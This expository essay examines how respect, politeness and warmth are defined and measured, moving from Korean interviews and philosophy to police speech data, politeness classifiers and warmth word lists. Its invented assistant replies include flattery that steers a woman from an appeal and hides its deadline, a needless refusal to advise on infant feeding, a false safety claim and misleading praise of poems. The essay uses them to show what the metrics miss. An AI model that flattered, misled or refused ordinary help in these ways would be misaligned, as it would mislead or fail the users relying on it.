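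The pair also changes the listener along with the sentence, so we can't tell which makes the difference. A cleaner test would use a command and a request addressed to the same father, each with and without honorifics. Korean speakers could then rate all four sentences for politeness and for deference. If the two ratings always rose and fell together, Hwang would be wrong.

Researchers have relied less on invention when studying deference. Fraser and Nolen (1981), in *The association of deference with linguistic form*, had English and Spanish speakers compare pairs of request forms to find out how deferential they considered each one. Kim, Winter and Brown, in *Beyond politeness markers*, asked Korean students to carry out the same tasks with a professor and with a close friend. The students used more honorifics with the professor and also changed their wording in other ways, which is good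 evidence that deference involves more than a short list of endings. However, a professor is both higher in rank than a friend and less close, so the experiment can't separate deference from social distance.

### What Korean speakers call respect

Kim and Brown interviewed 20 Korean speakers at a large university in Seoul, ten students in their early twenties and ten professors aged 44 to 62. In interviews averaging about 45 minutes, they asked each speaker what six everyday terms meant to them, three for good treatment and their three opposites. They noted whether each person described something owed to superiors ("vertical") or something owed regardless of rank ("horizontal"). The table shows the answers for the three positive terms.

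| Term | Vertical | Horizontal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yeyuy paluta*, to have correct civility | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| *Concwunghata*, to be respectful | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| *Chincelhata*, to be courteous | 1 | 19 | 0 |

Earlier accounts of Korean tended to equate respect with deference to elders. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees instead saw it as mutual, and many explained it as regard for someone as a fellow human being. One student argued that if respect were only for superiors, people would be free to disrespect their juniors, which she thought was plainly wrong. The interviewees did talk about honorifics, but mostly as a way of "raising" the other person, and *contay*, the linguists' word for deference, never came up.

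The interviewees associated courtesy with strangers and customer service, especially the smile of a shop assistant, and some called it insincere. One student said that you can be courteous to a person without respecting them. Some thought of courtesy as an optional extra, such as walking a lost stranger to their destination when directions would have been enough. Chat assistants serve strangers, so the interviewees might reasonably expect them to be courteous and still wonder whether they were respectful.

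Deference could even make people less candid. Another student estimated that you can be 90% honest with friends but only 30% honest in front of professors, and described glossing over differences of opinion with superiors. An assistant that deferred to its users like this would hold back disagreements they needed to hear.

The interviews covered twenty people at one university, who can't represent a country. All ten professors had lived abroad, eight of them in the United States, where they may have picked up more egalitarian ideas. Kim and Brown also collected definitions of words, not judgements of sentences, so they didn't settle whether Hwang's command to the father is polite. The interviews do show that these speakers distinguish respect from deference when they explain what they mean.

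Kim and Brown added the word *conkyeng* (reverence or esteem) for four of the interviewees, who all said that people direct it at role models or famous people because of their talents or deeds. A professor said that everyone has a right to be respected, but we don't have to revere everyone.

### Standing and merit

The philosopher Stephen Darwall drew much the same distinction in an influential article, "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977). He began from a puzzle, which Lingle sets out in *Rethinking Respect*. Many people believe that everyone is owed respect simply as a person, but also that people can earn respect or fail to deserve it. These beliefs seem to conflict, but Darwall argued that they are about two different attitudes.

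*Recognition respect* means giving proper weight to some fact about a person when deciding what to do. For the woman whose claim the council refused, one such fact is that the decision to appeal is hers, however clever or deserving she is. *Appraisal respect* is "an attitude of positive appraisal" of someone's character or of how they do something. People can deserve more or less of it.

Flattery can offer appraisal without recognition. The assistant might tell the woman, "You've handled this so sensibly, and someone as capable as you has better things to do than fight the council." This reply praises her but steers her away from an appeal she might want to make, and it still leaves out the deadline. A driving examiner who fails a learner and explains exactly which mistakes she made thinks poorly of her driving but recognizes her as someone who can use the truth. A program that scored praise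 as respect would rate the assistant's reply above the examiner's explanation.

Recognition respect can include deference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) gives the example of spectators who stand when a judge enters a courtroom. They recognise the judge's role but needn't think well of the judge. So a definition of respect as recognising a person's standing also has to specify which standing. A developer presumably wants every user to be respected as a person, a standing the spectators share with the judge.

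Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, contrasts *hierarchical respect*, which responds to differences in rank, power or merit and often shows itself as deference, with *egalitarian respect*, which responds to the dignity that all persons share. He traces the hierarchical meaning back to ancient Greece and argues that the egalitarian one became prominent mainly through the Enlightenment, especially Kant. Both meanings survive in ordinary speech, so when a study asks raters how "respectful" a reply is, one rater may look for words like "ma'am" and another for whether the reply mentions the deadline.

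People can also behave respectfully without having respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teenager who disdains adults but is respectful to her friend's parents as part of a scheme to get the car. On this view, her behaviour would express respect only if she behaved that way because she recognised that she owed it to the parents. Applied to a language model, this requirement is close to Borsboom's causal condition. A definition based on conduct is less demanding. Lingle observes that we can normally respect someone's rights simply by acting in some ways and not in others.

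Lingle doubts that a high opinion of someone is enough even for appraisal respect. She imagines a man called Stony who admires the many virtues of a woman called Saint but doesn't care at all what she thinks of him. He seems to admire her as one might admire a snow globe. For Lingle, respecting someone means valuing their perspective, making an effort to see things from it, and being open to its influence. This is mainly an account of the respect that people earn, but she argues that the respect owed to everyone derives from it.

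Her account suggests that an assistant that took the woman's perspective seriously might ask why she wanted to appeal. It would change its advice if she mentioned evidence that the council had overlooked, but not merely because she sounded annoyed. Agreeing with her at once would show no interest in her reasons, though it would be easier and would probably sound warmer.

### Formality and respect in police speech

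Philosophers can distinguish respect from formality, and some of the best evidence that ordinary readers can also tell them apart in real sentences comes from *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017). The study covered 981 traffic stops in Oakland, California, in April 2014, in which 245 officers stopped 682 Black drivers and 299 white drivers. Professional transcripts of the body camera footage contained 36,738 usable utterances by officers.

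Voigt and colleagues drew a random sample of 414 of these utterances, 312 addressed to Black drivers and 102 to white drivers. At least ten people rated each one on four-point scales for how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was. The raters read the officer's words and whatever the driver had said just before, but didn't know the driver's race or gender. Their ratings were moderately to highly consistent, with Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, between 0.73 and 0.91.

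Officers' words to Black drivers got lower ratings on all five scales. The gap was 0.26 points for impartial, 0.24 for friendly, 0.23 for both respectful and polite, and 0.16 for formal.

The scales overlap, so Voigt and colleagues used *principal component analysis*, which replaces correlated scales with a few weighted combinations that capture most of their variation.

| Component | Share of variance | Scales it mainly combines | Difference (white minus Black drivers) |
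|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 71.3% | Impartial, respectful, friendly and polite, with some weight on formal | 0.17 |
| Formality | 21.9% | Formal, with a slight negative weight on friendly | −0.01 |

The differences are in standard deviations. Five unrelated scales with equal spread would produce five components with 20% of the variance each, so Formality captures about as much variation as one scale. The racial gap appears in Respect but not in Formality. The plain "formal" ratings do show a gap, but it disappears once the analysis separates formality from respect, possibly because raters who found an officer respectful also tended to rate him as a bit more formal.

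The 95% confidence interval for the Respect gap ran from 0.00 to 0.33, so these 414 utterances alone are rather weak evidence for the gap. The Respect and Formality components are uncorrelated because principal component analysis constructs them that way, so their lack of correlation doesn't show how people perceive police officers. Better evidence that the two differ would be that they follow different patterns across many more conversations.

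Voigt and colleagues built a statistical model of each component. The models count features of an utterance, most of them from politeness theory, and weight each feature to match the human ratings. Apologies, thanks, reassurance ("no problem") and concern for safety ("drive safe") raise the Respect score, while informal titles ("my man") and stumbles ("that- that's") lower it.

*Adjusted R-squared* is the share of the variation in ratings that a model accounts for, corrected for the number of features it uses. It was 0.258 for Respect and 0.190 for Formality, so the models left about three-quarters of the variation in Respect and four-fifths of the variation in Formality unexplained. Individual raters also disagreed with one another a good deal. The Respect model's typical error was 0.840, almost the same as the 0.842 for an average human rater compared with the others. The Formality model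 did worse than the average rater, with an error of 0.882 against 0.764.

Voigt and colleagues then scored all 36,738 utterances. They controlled for the driver's age and gender, the officer's race, whether the officer searched the driver or the car, and whether the stop ended in a warning, a ticket or an arrest. What officers said to white drivers still scored higher on Respect, by 0.05 in standardised units (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.08). The average difference is small, but it is larger at the extremes. White drivers were 57% more likely to hear one of the most respectful tenth of utterances, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one of the least respectful tenth. The gap was present in the first 5% of a stop, before most drivers had said much. They again found no link between Formality and the driver's race.

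Officers also tended to start a stop formally and become less formal as it went on, while their Respect scores rose. A researcher who used formality as a proxy for respect would have missed the racial gap and concluded that officers grew less respectful as they talked. Likewise, an assistant that switches from official prose to plain speech with the woman who has the rent claim isn't necessarily being less respectful.

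Voigt and colleagues separated formality from respect but not politeness from respect, because the polite and friendly ratings went into the same component as the respectful ones. Kim and Brown's interviewees, however, easily distinguished courtesy from respect when they explained the words. The difference might be due to language or culture, but the tasks were also very different. A rater who sees one or two lines of a traffic stop has little to judge except the officer's manner, and after marking him as polite may well mark him as respectful too.

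The raters also couldn't tell whether an officer had a good reason for the stop or was giving the driver correct information. Respect scores were slightly higher when the officer issued a ticket. The scores therefore measure how respectful an officer's words sound to an observer, which matters a great deal for public trust in the police but doesn't cover everything an officer owes a driver.

Voigt and colleagues released their code and anonymised data in *PNAS 2017 Replication Code and Data* (2017), but withheld the transcripts for privacy reasons. Other researchers can reuse the method, but to separate politeness from respect they would need a sample with enough cases where an officer shows one without the other. For example, an officer might courteously refuse to tell a driver why he stopped her, or brusquely explain how she could contest the ticket and by what date.

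## What do automated politeness classifiers measure?

Many programs that score politeness in English are based on the Stanford Politeness Corpus, a collection of 10,957 requests that people rated for politeness. *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) used the corpus to test politeness theory and to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts texts into categories. Researchers still apply the paper's politeness markers to conversations with language models, although the corpus contains only requests that people wrote to one another.

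### How people rated the requests

The requests come from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors write to one another, and from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users comment on posts to ask for details or propose changes. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues took 4,353 requests from Wikipedia and 6,604 from Stack Exchange. They chose only requests that were two sentences long and ended with a question, to limit the effect of length on the ratings.

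The raters were paid online workers living in the United States. They imagined that a co-worker had sent them each request by email, then moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Five people rated each request. Because some people use more of a slider than others, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues standardised every rating against the same person's other ratings:

$z = (x - m)/s$

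Here $x$ is the rating, $m$ is the rater's average rating, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that rater's ratings. Suppose one rater averages 60 on a slider from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. A rating of 80 from this rater becomes (80 − 60)/20 = 1. A rating of 80 from a rater who averages 75 with a standard deviation of 5 also becomes 1. The request's politeness score is the average of its five standardised ratings.

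Standardising the ratings corrects for some raters being more lenient than others, but it also leaves zero without a fixed meaning. Even if the raters had found every request fairly polite, many requests would still have scored below zero. So the score shows only how polite five Americans found a request compared with other requests.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues also wrote rules to find 20 kinds of marker in the Wikipedia requests, then averaged the scores of the requests that contained each kind. The table shows ten of the 20. A random sample of requests would average 0, with 25% in the politest quarter.

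| Marker | Example | Average score | In politest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 | 78% |
| "Deference" | "Nice work so far on your rewrite" | 0.78 | 70% |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could you" or "would you" | "Could/Would you" | 0.47 | 52% |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 | 53% |
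| Hedge | "I suggest we start with" | 0.14 | 28% |
| Direct question | "What is your native language?" | −0.27 | 15% |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 | 22% |
| "You" at the start | "You've reverted yourself" | −0.30 | 17% |
| Claim of fact | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 | 13% |

The two results for "please" show why grammar matters. In mid-sentence the word usually accompanies a softer form such as "could you", but at the start it usually introduces a command. A program that counted every "please" as polite would score some impolite requests as polite. The rules in the 2013 study avoid that mistake.

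### What the accuracy figures mean

To train the classifier, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues sorted each community's requests by score, labelled the top quarter polite and the bottom quarter impolite, and left out the rest. The classifier learned which markers and individual words tend to go with each label. They also trained a simpler version on words alone.

The next table shows how often each version chose the right label. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the human figures, three new people rated each request, and their average rating counted as correct if it fell on the same side of zero as the original label.

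| Trained on | Tested on | Words alone | Words and markers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 79.8% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange | 74.5% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| Wikipedia | Stack Exchange | 64.2% | 67.5% | 80.9% |
| Stack Exchange | Wikipedia | 72.2% | 75.4% | 86.7% |

On Wikipedia requests, the classifier's accuracy was within three points of human accuracy. Adding politeness markers improved accuracy by only about four points over words alone, so most of the classifier's success came from vocabulary. When Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues tested the Wikipedia classifier on Stack Exchange requests, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, little more than halfway between chance and human accuracy. Both sites' requests are short and written by people online. An assistant's replies differ much more from the training data, so accuracy could easily drop further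 on them.

The middle half of the requests is a problem even within Wikipedia. All five raters fell on the same side of the slider for only 3% to 8% of these requests, compared with 37% to 62% in the outer quarters. If each rater had picked a side by coin toss, all five would have matched about 6% of the time. The low figure is partly a result of sorting requests by their average score, since requests that everyone finds polite tend to end up in the top quarter. Still, these requests gave a classifier little agreement to learn from, so leaving them out of training was sensible.

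But anyone who uses the classifier on new text can't leave out the middle, because they don't know in advance which texts belong there. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues later scored about 400,000 requests of every kind. The program gives each request a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that it belongs in the polite category, not a measure of how polite it is. A quick "thanks" might raise that probability to nearly 1, even if most people would call the request only mildly polite.

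The scores vary as politeness theory predicts. Brown and Levinson expected people to be less polite when they have more power over the hearer. Wikipedia's elections for administrators, who can block other editors and delete articles, offer a way to test this. Before the elections, the eventual winners made more polite requests than the losers, with average scores of 0.46 and 0.37. Afterwards, the winners became less polite and the losers became more polite. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found the same patterns when they used human ratings instead of the classifier's scores.

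This is good evidence that the classifier detects politeness in requests, but it is also a reason not to treat the score as a measure of character. An editor's character is presumably much the same the week after an election as the week before, but the score changes with the editor's position.

### From requests to replies

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied requests because a request imposes on the hearer, which gives the speaker a reason to be polite. The *Stanford Politeness API* (2017), software based on their work, is a classifier "for requests". Assistants make some requests, for instance when they need more information, but they mostly answer, advise, correct and refuse.

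The same words can serve a different purpose in a reply than in a request. "Could you" softens a request by leaving the hearer room to say no. An assistant is most likely to use it when asking the user to clarify something or consult someone else, so it will tend to appear in replies that leave more work to the user. The purpose of hedges changes even more. "Might" reduces the pressure on the hearer in "Might you have time to look at this?", but it makes a medical claim less certain in "The dose might be 10 mg."

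Markers of impoliteness have the same problem. Editors who open with "You" are often accusing someone, but "You can still appeal" is good news. Editors who write "In fact" are often arguing, but an assistant might use the phrase to correct a mistake that would otherwise cost the user money.

Academic authors' replies to reviewers are closer to an assistant's work, since the authors answer questions and explain themselves. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) reports politeness scores, from 0 to 10, for sentences from such replies at a language-technology conference. A sentence thanking a reviewer for "his helpful comments" scored highest, at 9.6. A neutral explanation of how part of a model processes its input scored 2.4, among the ten lowest. The explanation wasn't rude, and it may have been more useful to the reviewer than the thanks.

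The "deference" marker has a more basic fault in its name. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues class the marker as positive politeness, and their example, "Nice work so far on your rewrite", is praise. But Brown and Levinson's book lists "Give deference" under negative politeness, along with minimising the imposition. Praise is closer to their positive strategy of exaggerating approval of the hearer.

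People often say "nice work" to someone whose work they are entitled to judge, as a teacher does to a pupil. A junior clerk who said it to a judge about her latest ruling would sound presumptuous. So a researcher who took the marker's name literally could report that an assistant is deferential when it has been giving compliments.

### Two replies, marker by marker

Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether a ten-month-old can have honey. A polite but unhelpful reply might be, "Hi! Great question, and thank you for asking. I'm sorry, but I can't advise on feeding. Could you please ask your doctor?" A curt but useful one might be, "You shouldn't. In fact, honey can cause botulism, a dangerous illness, in babies under one. Wait until the first birthday."

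The table matches the main markers in each reply to their averages in the Wikipedia requests.

| Marker | Average in requests | Courteous reply | Curt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.87 | "thank you" | |
| "Deference" | 0.78 | "Great question" | |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | 0.49 | "please" | |
| "Could you" | 0.47 | "Could you" | |
| Greeting | 0.43 | "Hi" | |
| Apology | 0.36 | "sorry" | |
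| Positive word | 0.12 | "Great" | |
| Negative word | −0.13 | | "dangerous" |
| "You" at the start | −0.30 | | "You shouldn't" |
| Claim of fact | −0.38 | | "In fact" |

Adding up the averages in each column doesn't give a valid score for a reply, because the averages aren't weights. The sums would be 3.52 for the courteous reply and −0.81 for the curt one. The standard deviation of the request scores was 0.7, so 3.52 would be five standard deviations above the average, far politer than almost any real request.

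The total is too high because the averages overlap. The 0.49 for "please" is the average score of whole requests that contain the word, and many of those also contain "could you". Even if raters cared only about "could you", "please" would have a high average because the two often appear together, and adding the averages would count one effect twice. The classifier avoids this by learning weights for all its features together, so the table isn't enough to work out its score for these replies. The classifier would very probably still rate the courteous reply as more polite.

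That rating would be correct, since the first reply is more polite, but it would be wrong to conclude that the assistant cares more about the baby. Adding the false sentence "Honey is safe for babies" would make the courteous reply dangerous rather than merely unhelpful. All seven of its politeness markers would remain, so the marker list could not distinguish the two versions.

### Newer tools, many of the same markers

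Later researchers made the markers easier to use. ConvoKit, a toolkit for analysing conversations, includes a module that searches for many of them. *Politeness Strategies*, the module's guide, traces it to the annotated requests. *The politeness Package* (Yeomans, Kantor and Tingley, 2018) introduced a tool for the statistical language R that combines the 2013 markers with those from the study of police speech in Oakland. The tool has since gained other markers, such as explicit statements of understanding and of disagreement.

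In their 2025 guide to the package, Yeomans and colleagues warn that a universal "politeness classifier" would be difficult to build, or misleading, because the markers and effects of politeness vary with the situation. They prefer to count each marker separately, so that researchers can relate the counts to something they know about their own texts. However, *Detecting Politeness Features in Text*, the manual by Yeomans, Kantor and Tingley, describes a ready-made politeness model, trained on the 2013 data, that anyone can run on any English text to get a single score.

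The guide's example shows how much the results depend on the labels a researcher supplies. People wrote messages offering $115 for a used phone. Half were told to sound "warm and friendly" and half "tough and firm". The package can sort the messages by this instruction and print examples under the headings "Most Polite" and "Least Polite". One "Least Polite" message says that the buyer "would be so grateful" and ends with "Please accept this offer." It is listed there because its writer was in the tough group, regardless of how polite the seller might have found it.

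Researchers also have to decide whether to adjust for length. Yeomans and colleagues advise against dividing marker counts by word count as a default, because brevity can itself be rude, as in "being short" with someone. They accept it where lengths vary a lot for reasons unrelated to politeness. Dividing by word count gives one "thank you" 100 times as much weight in an assistant's ten-word reply as in a thousand-word reply. Raw counts favor longer replies, which have more room for markers.

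Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, divided marker counts by message length when they applied 32 of the package's markers to 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people. The adjustment was warranted because ChatGPT's messages were far longer than the human ones. They grouped hedges, apologies, thanks, "please" and indirect requests as "modulation", and tested whether a message with more modulation led to a next message that was more similar to it. The similarity score averaged four comparisons: shared vocabulary, function words such as "the" and "of", politeness markers and emotional tone.

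More modulation went with greater similarity in the next message in the human conversations (a coefficient of 0.303), but with less similarity when ChatGPT used it (−0.470). Mitiaeva and Xiao suggest that softening may not work as a social signal when it comes from an AI. A simpler possible explanation is that ChatGPT often apologises when it refuses or has made a mistake, and the user might then change the subject or rephrase the request.

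The study shows that a marker validated on human conversations can predict something different about what happens next when a model produces it, so the marker needs to be validated again. We can't conclude from this that politeness from an AI puts people off, because the two sets of conversations also differed in purpose and all the AI conversations involved OpenAI's models.

Choi and Nixon (2026), in *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, adapted 11 of the 2013 markers to study teams of people and AI systems. They wanted to measure "affective climate", meaning whether a team's conversation supports social safety and mutual respect. Their program checks whether teammates echo the markers in a message over the next few messages. For two messages, it represents each as a list of marker rates and computes the *cosine similarity* of the lists:

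$\mathrm{sim}(p, q) = \dfrac{p \cdot q}{\|p\|\,\|q\|}$

The result is 1 if the messages use the same markers in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. Suppose someone writes, "Sorry, the file's gone." If a teammate answers, "Sorry, mine too," both messages contain only an apology, so the similarity is 1. If the teammate answers, "Thanks for telling us," one message contains only an apology and the other only gratitude, so the similarity is 0, even though this answer is probably kinder. The formula therefore measures imitation more directly than respect. Choi and Nixon present the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge that politeness depends heavily on context.

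Other researchers replaced hand-written rules with neural networks, which learn their own features from examples. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, used a politeness classifier to score replies from six dialogue systems, and also asked people to rate them. Each system's average classifier score and average human rating had a correlation of 0.827 across the six systems. This agreement is encouraging, but with so few systems, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.98. A correlation between system averages also doesn't show that the classifier can score individual replies accurately. Politeness scores don't measure dialogue quality either, so the system that lost the most quality in becoming polite would have looked good on politeness alone.

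*TyDiP* (2022) extended this kind of classifier to nine languages. But a classifier can miss cultural rules even in English text. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) ran Intel's Polite Guard on replies by Meta's Llama 3 to scenes set in Iran. Polite Guard labelled 84.5% of the replies polite or somewhat polite. Only 41.7% followed Persian etiquette where it called for *taarof*, a ritual politeness that can require people to refuse an offer several times before accepting. A common mistake was to accept at once, which a program trained on English manners could easily label polite. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites the gap as a reminder to question whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

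A researcher can also use a judge model and tell it to consider more than the wording. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) instructs its judge not to assign labels from markers alone.

### Do people prefer politer replies?

If politeness strategies determined which replies people liked, a classifier could at least help developers predict users' preferences. Zhao and Hawkins (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. They used short scenes in which someone asks for an opinion. In one, Jenny has written a poem and asks Karen, who knows a lot about poetry, what she thought of it. The scene shows Karen's true opinion as 0 to 3 hearts. It may also give her the goal of informing Jenny, making her feel good, or both.

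In the first experiment, Zhao and Hawkins had language models choose one of eight answers, such as "It was bad" or "It wasn't terrible", and compared their choices with those of people in an earlier study. The larger models chose much as people did. GPT-4o's choices correlated with the human ones at 0.75, compared with 0.11 for a small version of Llama. When the speaker had to be both informative and kind about a very bad performance, people and the best-fitting open model preferred "It wasn't terrible" to "It was bad". When the goal was only to inform, models sometimes still softened the verdict where people gave it plainly.

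A simple word list would handle negation badly, because it counts "terrible" as negative in both "It was terrible" and "It wasn't terrible". Yeomans and colleagues note in their guide that the R package also ignores negation unless the user installs software that analyses grammar.

In the second experiment, people and models wrote their own replies. Zhao and Hawkins collected 624 from people and 624 from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have since replaced. Another 156 people then read unlabeled pairs of replies to the same scene, one from a person and one from a model, and chose the one they preferred. They chose the model's reply in 66% of trials. The preference was strongest when the goal was to inform (72%) and weakest when the scene gave no goal (58%).

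Zhao and Hawkins also labelled the politeness strategies in every reply, combining Brown and Levinson's strategies with the 2013 markers but moving deference back to negative politeness. Two language models proposed the labels, and the researchers checked and corrected them. Both people and models gave more praise as the number of hearts increased. People also hedged less when they had good news, while the models kept using more negative politeness. One person wrote that a poem worth two hearts out of three "has merit and it's pretty good". A model said it liked most of the poem but "there's definitely room for improvement in a few places".

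Zhao and Hawkins worry that people could take such hedged praise as less favourable than it was meant to be, though they didn't test this. They measured the difference in overall strategy use with *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they become more different. The table compares the replies.

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Human and model replies | 0.023 |
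| Preferred and rejected replies | 0.008 |
| Replies to the worst and best performances | 0.286 |

The difference between people and models was statistically significant, but much smaller than the change in strategy between terrible and excellent performances. It also depended on judgement calls about the labels. GPT-4.1's original labels differed from the corrected ones by 0.073, more than people differed from models. This doesn't invalidate the result, because the same corrected labels covered both groups, but another team might well get a somewhat different figure.

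The difference between preferred and rejected replies wasn't significant (p = 0.087), though this doesn't prove that strategies had no effect on preference. A richer analysis of the text predicted which reply people preferred with only about 54% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. The same approach could tell human replies from model replies with about 83% accuracy. Zhao and Hawkins don't know what drove people's choices, but they suspect that some evaluators paid little attention to the hearts and the goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

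A single politeness score would make these results even harder to interpret. In the 2013 requests, hedges averaged 0.14 and positive words 0.12, so a program could give an enthusiastic "wonderful" and a cautious "perhaps" much the same credit. Suppose two models each review one good poem and one bad poem, with these invented marker counts:

| Model | Poem | Praise and friendliness | Hedges and apologies | Total |
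|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | Bad | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | Good | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | Bad | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Model A praises the good poem freely and hedges about the bad one. Model B does the reverse, which would mislead both poets. With a single score, all four replies get a 4. Scoring praise and hedging separately doesn't help if a researcher adds up each score across poems, because both models then get 5 for praise and 3 for hedging.

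The models look different only when the researcher separates the good poem from the bad one. Zhao and Hawkins could do that because their scenes specified how many hearts each performance deserved. Ordinary conversations don't include such ratings, so somebody would have to read and judge the poem before they could tell whether the praise was honest.

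## What do automated warmth scores measure?

Psychologists who study warmth usually count honesty as part of it, so misleading praise should lower a warmth score just as a cold tone does. But programs calculate these scores from the words in a text or from the probabilities a language model assigns to the text, and neither method checks whether the text is honest.

### Two parts of warmth

The psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues proposed the *stereotype content model* in 2002 to explain how people judge social groups. In this model, warmth is how well-intentioned a group seems, and competence is how able it seems to act on its intentions. Many Americans stereotype elderly people as warm but not very competent, and business people as competent but cold. People also tend to see those who cooperate with them as warmer than those who compete with them.

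The model describes impressions, which can be wrong. For example, an accountant may be kinder than the stereotype of accountants. Even a perfect measure of perceived warmth would therefore show only how a language model comes across.

Koch, Smith and colleagues (2024) later divided warmth into friendliness and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness, in *Validating a brief measure of four facets of social evaluation*. Their team includes Fiske and supporters of rival models. In studies with about 6,400 people in the United States, the four-part model fitted ratings of groups and individuals better than a model with only warmth and competence. Because the four-part model splits both dimensions, the comparison doesn't show how much splitting warmth alone improved the fit.

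Koch and colleagues also asked people how they would act in games for money. In one, you win $10 if a die shows five or six. You can reveal the result publicly or let another person report it in secret, knowing that they could lie for you. In another, someone recommends an option but may have misled you to earn more. How friendly a person seemed best predicted whether people would rely on their loyalty, and how moral they seemed best predicted whether people would take their advice, each in at least one of two studies. Someone who asks a chatbot about warfarin is in much the same position as a player in the second game, because they need honest advice more than a friend who would lie for them.

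The everyday word "warm" tends to hide the difference between friendliness and morality. Koch and colleagues measured friendliness with the words "warm" and "friendly", and morality with "honest" and "sincere". If researchers ask only how warm a reply is, they may learn mostly how friendly it seems.

Friendliness affects how people respond to chatbots. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show low, medium or high warmth and competence in conversations with 58 people, most of them young adults. Going from low to high warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.31 points on a seven-point scale, but raised trust by only 0.60. Going from low to high competence raised trust by 2.31 points. These users may have been judging mainly whether the answers were right, so we can't infer from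 the result how much they trusted the chatbot's intentions.

### Counting warm words

The simplest programs count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which psychologists have used for decades, calculates the share of a text's words that fall into categories such as pronouns, social words and positive tone. Warm writing may use many of these words, but a cheerful advertisement could score highly in every category.

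In *Words of Warmth*, Mohammad (2025) built a more specific list of over 26,000 English words. Online workers rated how strongly people associate each word with trustworthiness and, separately, with sociability, on scales from −3 to 3. To check reliability, he repeatedly split the ratings at random into two halves and found correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 between the halves' scores, so similar raters would probably produce almost the same scores again.

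A word's warmth score is its sociability rating or its trust rating, whichever is further from zero. "Uplifting" is rated 3 for sociability and 0.67 for trust, so its warmth is 3. Mohammad chose this rule because people can seem warm by being kind or by being honest, and needn't be both. But the rule gives odd results when the two ratings conflict. If raters gave "smooth-talking" 2.0 for sociability and −2.1 for trust, its warmth would be −2.1, but if they gave it 2.1 and −2.0, its warmth would be 2.1. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the separate ratings, which Mohammad also published.

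The topic of a text can affect its score too. Raters scored many words for inanimate objects as moderately unsociable, so instructions for repairing a boiler could score as colder than gossip about a party, however considerate the writer was. Mohammad warns against judging a single sentence by the scores of its words. He also recommends making claims about the use of warm words rather than the warmth of the speaker. The list is better suited to comparing thousands of texts, though a fair comparison of two models would still need texts on similar topics.

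A word list also ignores whom each word describes. In "Your landlord was cruel, and you deserve better," the word "cruel" makes the landlord seem cold, but the speaker sounds sympathetic. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) partly solves this by naming a target for each sentence. Raters scored how trustworthy, sociable and competent the target seemed in 1,633 sentence-target pairs, mostly from social media posts about politicians or social groups. A program trained on these ratings could rate the landlord as cold, but it still wouldn't measure the warmth of the assistant that wrote the sentence.

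The ratings also show how hard it can be to separate the two parts of warmth in text. Trust and sociability had a correlation of 0.79, even though mostly different people rated each one. The split-half reliabilities were 0.76 for trust and 0.68 for sociability, but those figures use only half the raters at a time. A standard adjustment estimates the reliability $R$ of the full set from the half-set figure $r$:

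$R = \dfrac{2r}{1 + r}$

This gives about 0.86 for trust and 0.81 for sociability. The highest correlation we could expect between them is then √(0.86 × 0.81), or about 0.84, so 0.79 is close to the maximum.

Trust and sociability may still be different things. In the posts that also had sentiment labels, both correlated almost as strongly with the post's overall sentiment (0.72 and 0.73), so raters may have been detecting mainly whether the writer liked the target. Friendly liars and gruff but honest people would separate the two traits, but political arguments on social media are a poor place to find them.

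### How SocioT Warmth works

*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) introduced SocioT Warmth, a score that doesn't need a word list. It estimates whether a text is more likely to follow the mention of a warm speaker or a cold one. It uses GPT-2, a 2019 language model that can calculate the probability of any string of words.

The program takes the first 300 characters of a text and places each of eight openings in front of them. Four have warm speakers ("The friend said", and the same with "lover", "mentor" and "idol"). The other four have cold speakers ("The stranger said", and the same with "enemy", "examiner" and "dictator"). GPT-2 calculates the probability of each opening followed by the text. The program adds the four warm probabilities to get $P_{\text{warm}}$ and the four cold ones to get $P_{\text{cold}}$, then takes the natural logarithm of their ratio:

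$T(s) = \ln \dfrac{P_{\text{warm}}(s)}{P_{\text{cold}}(s)}$

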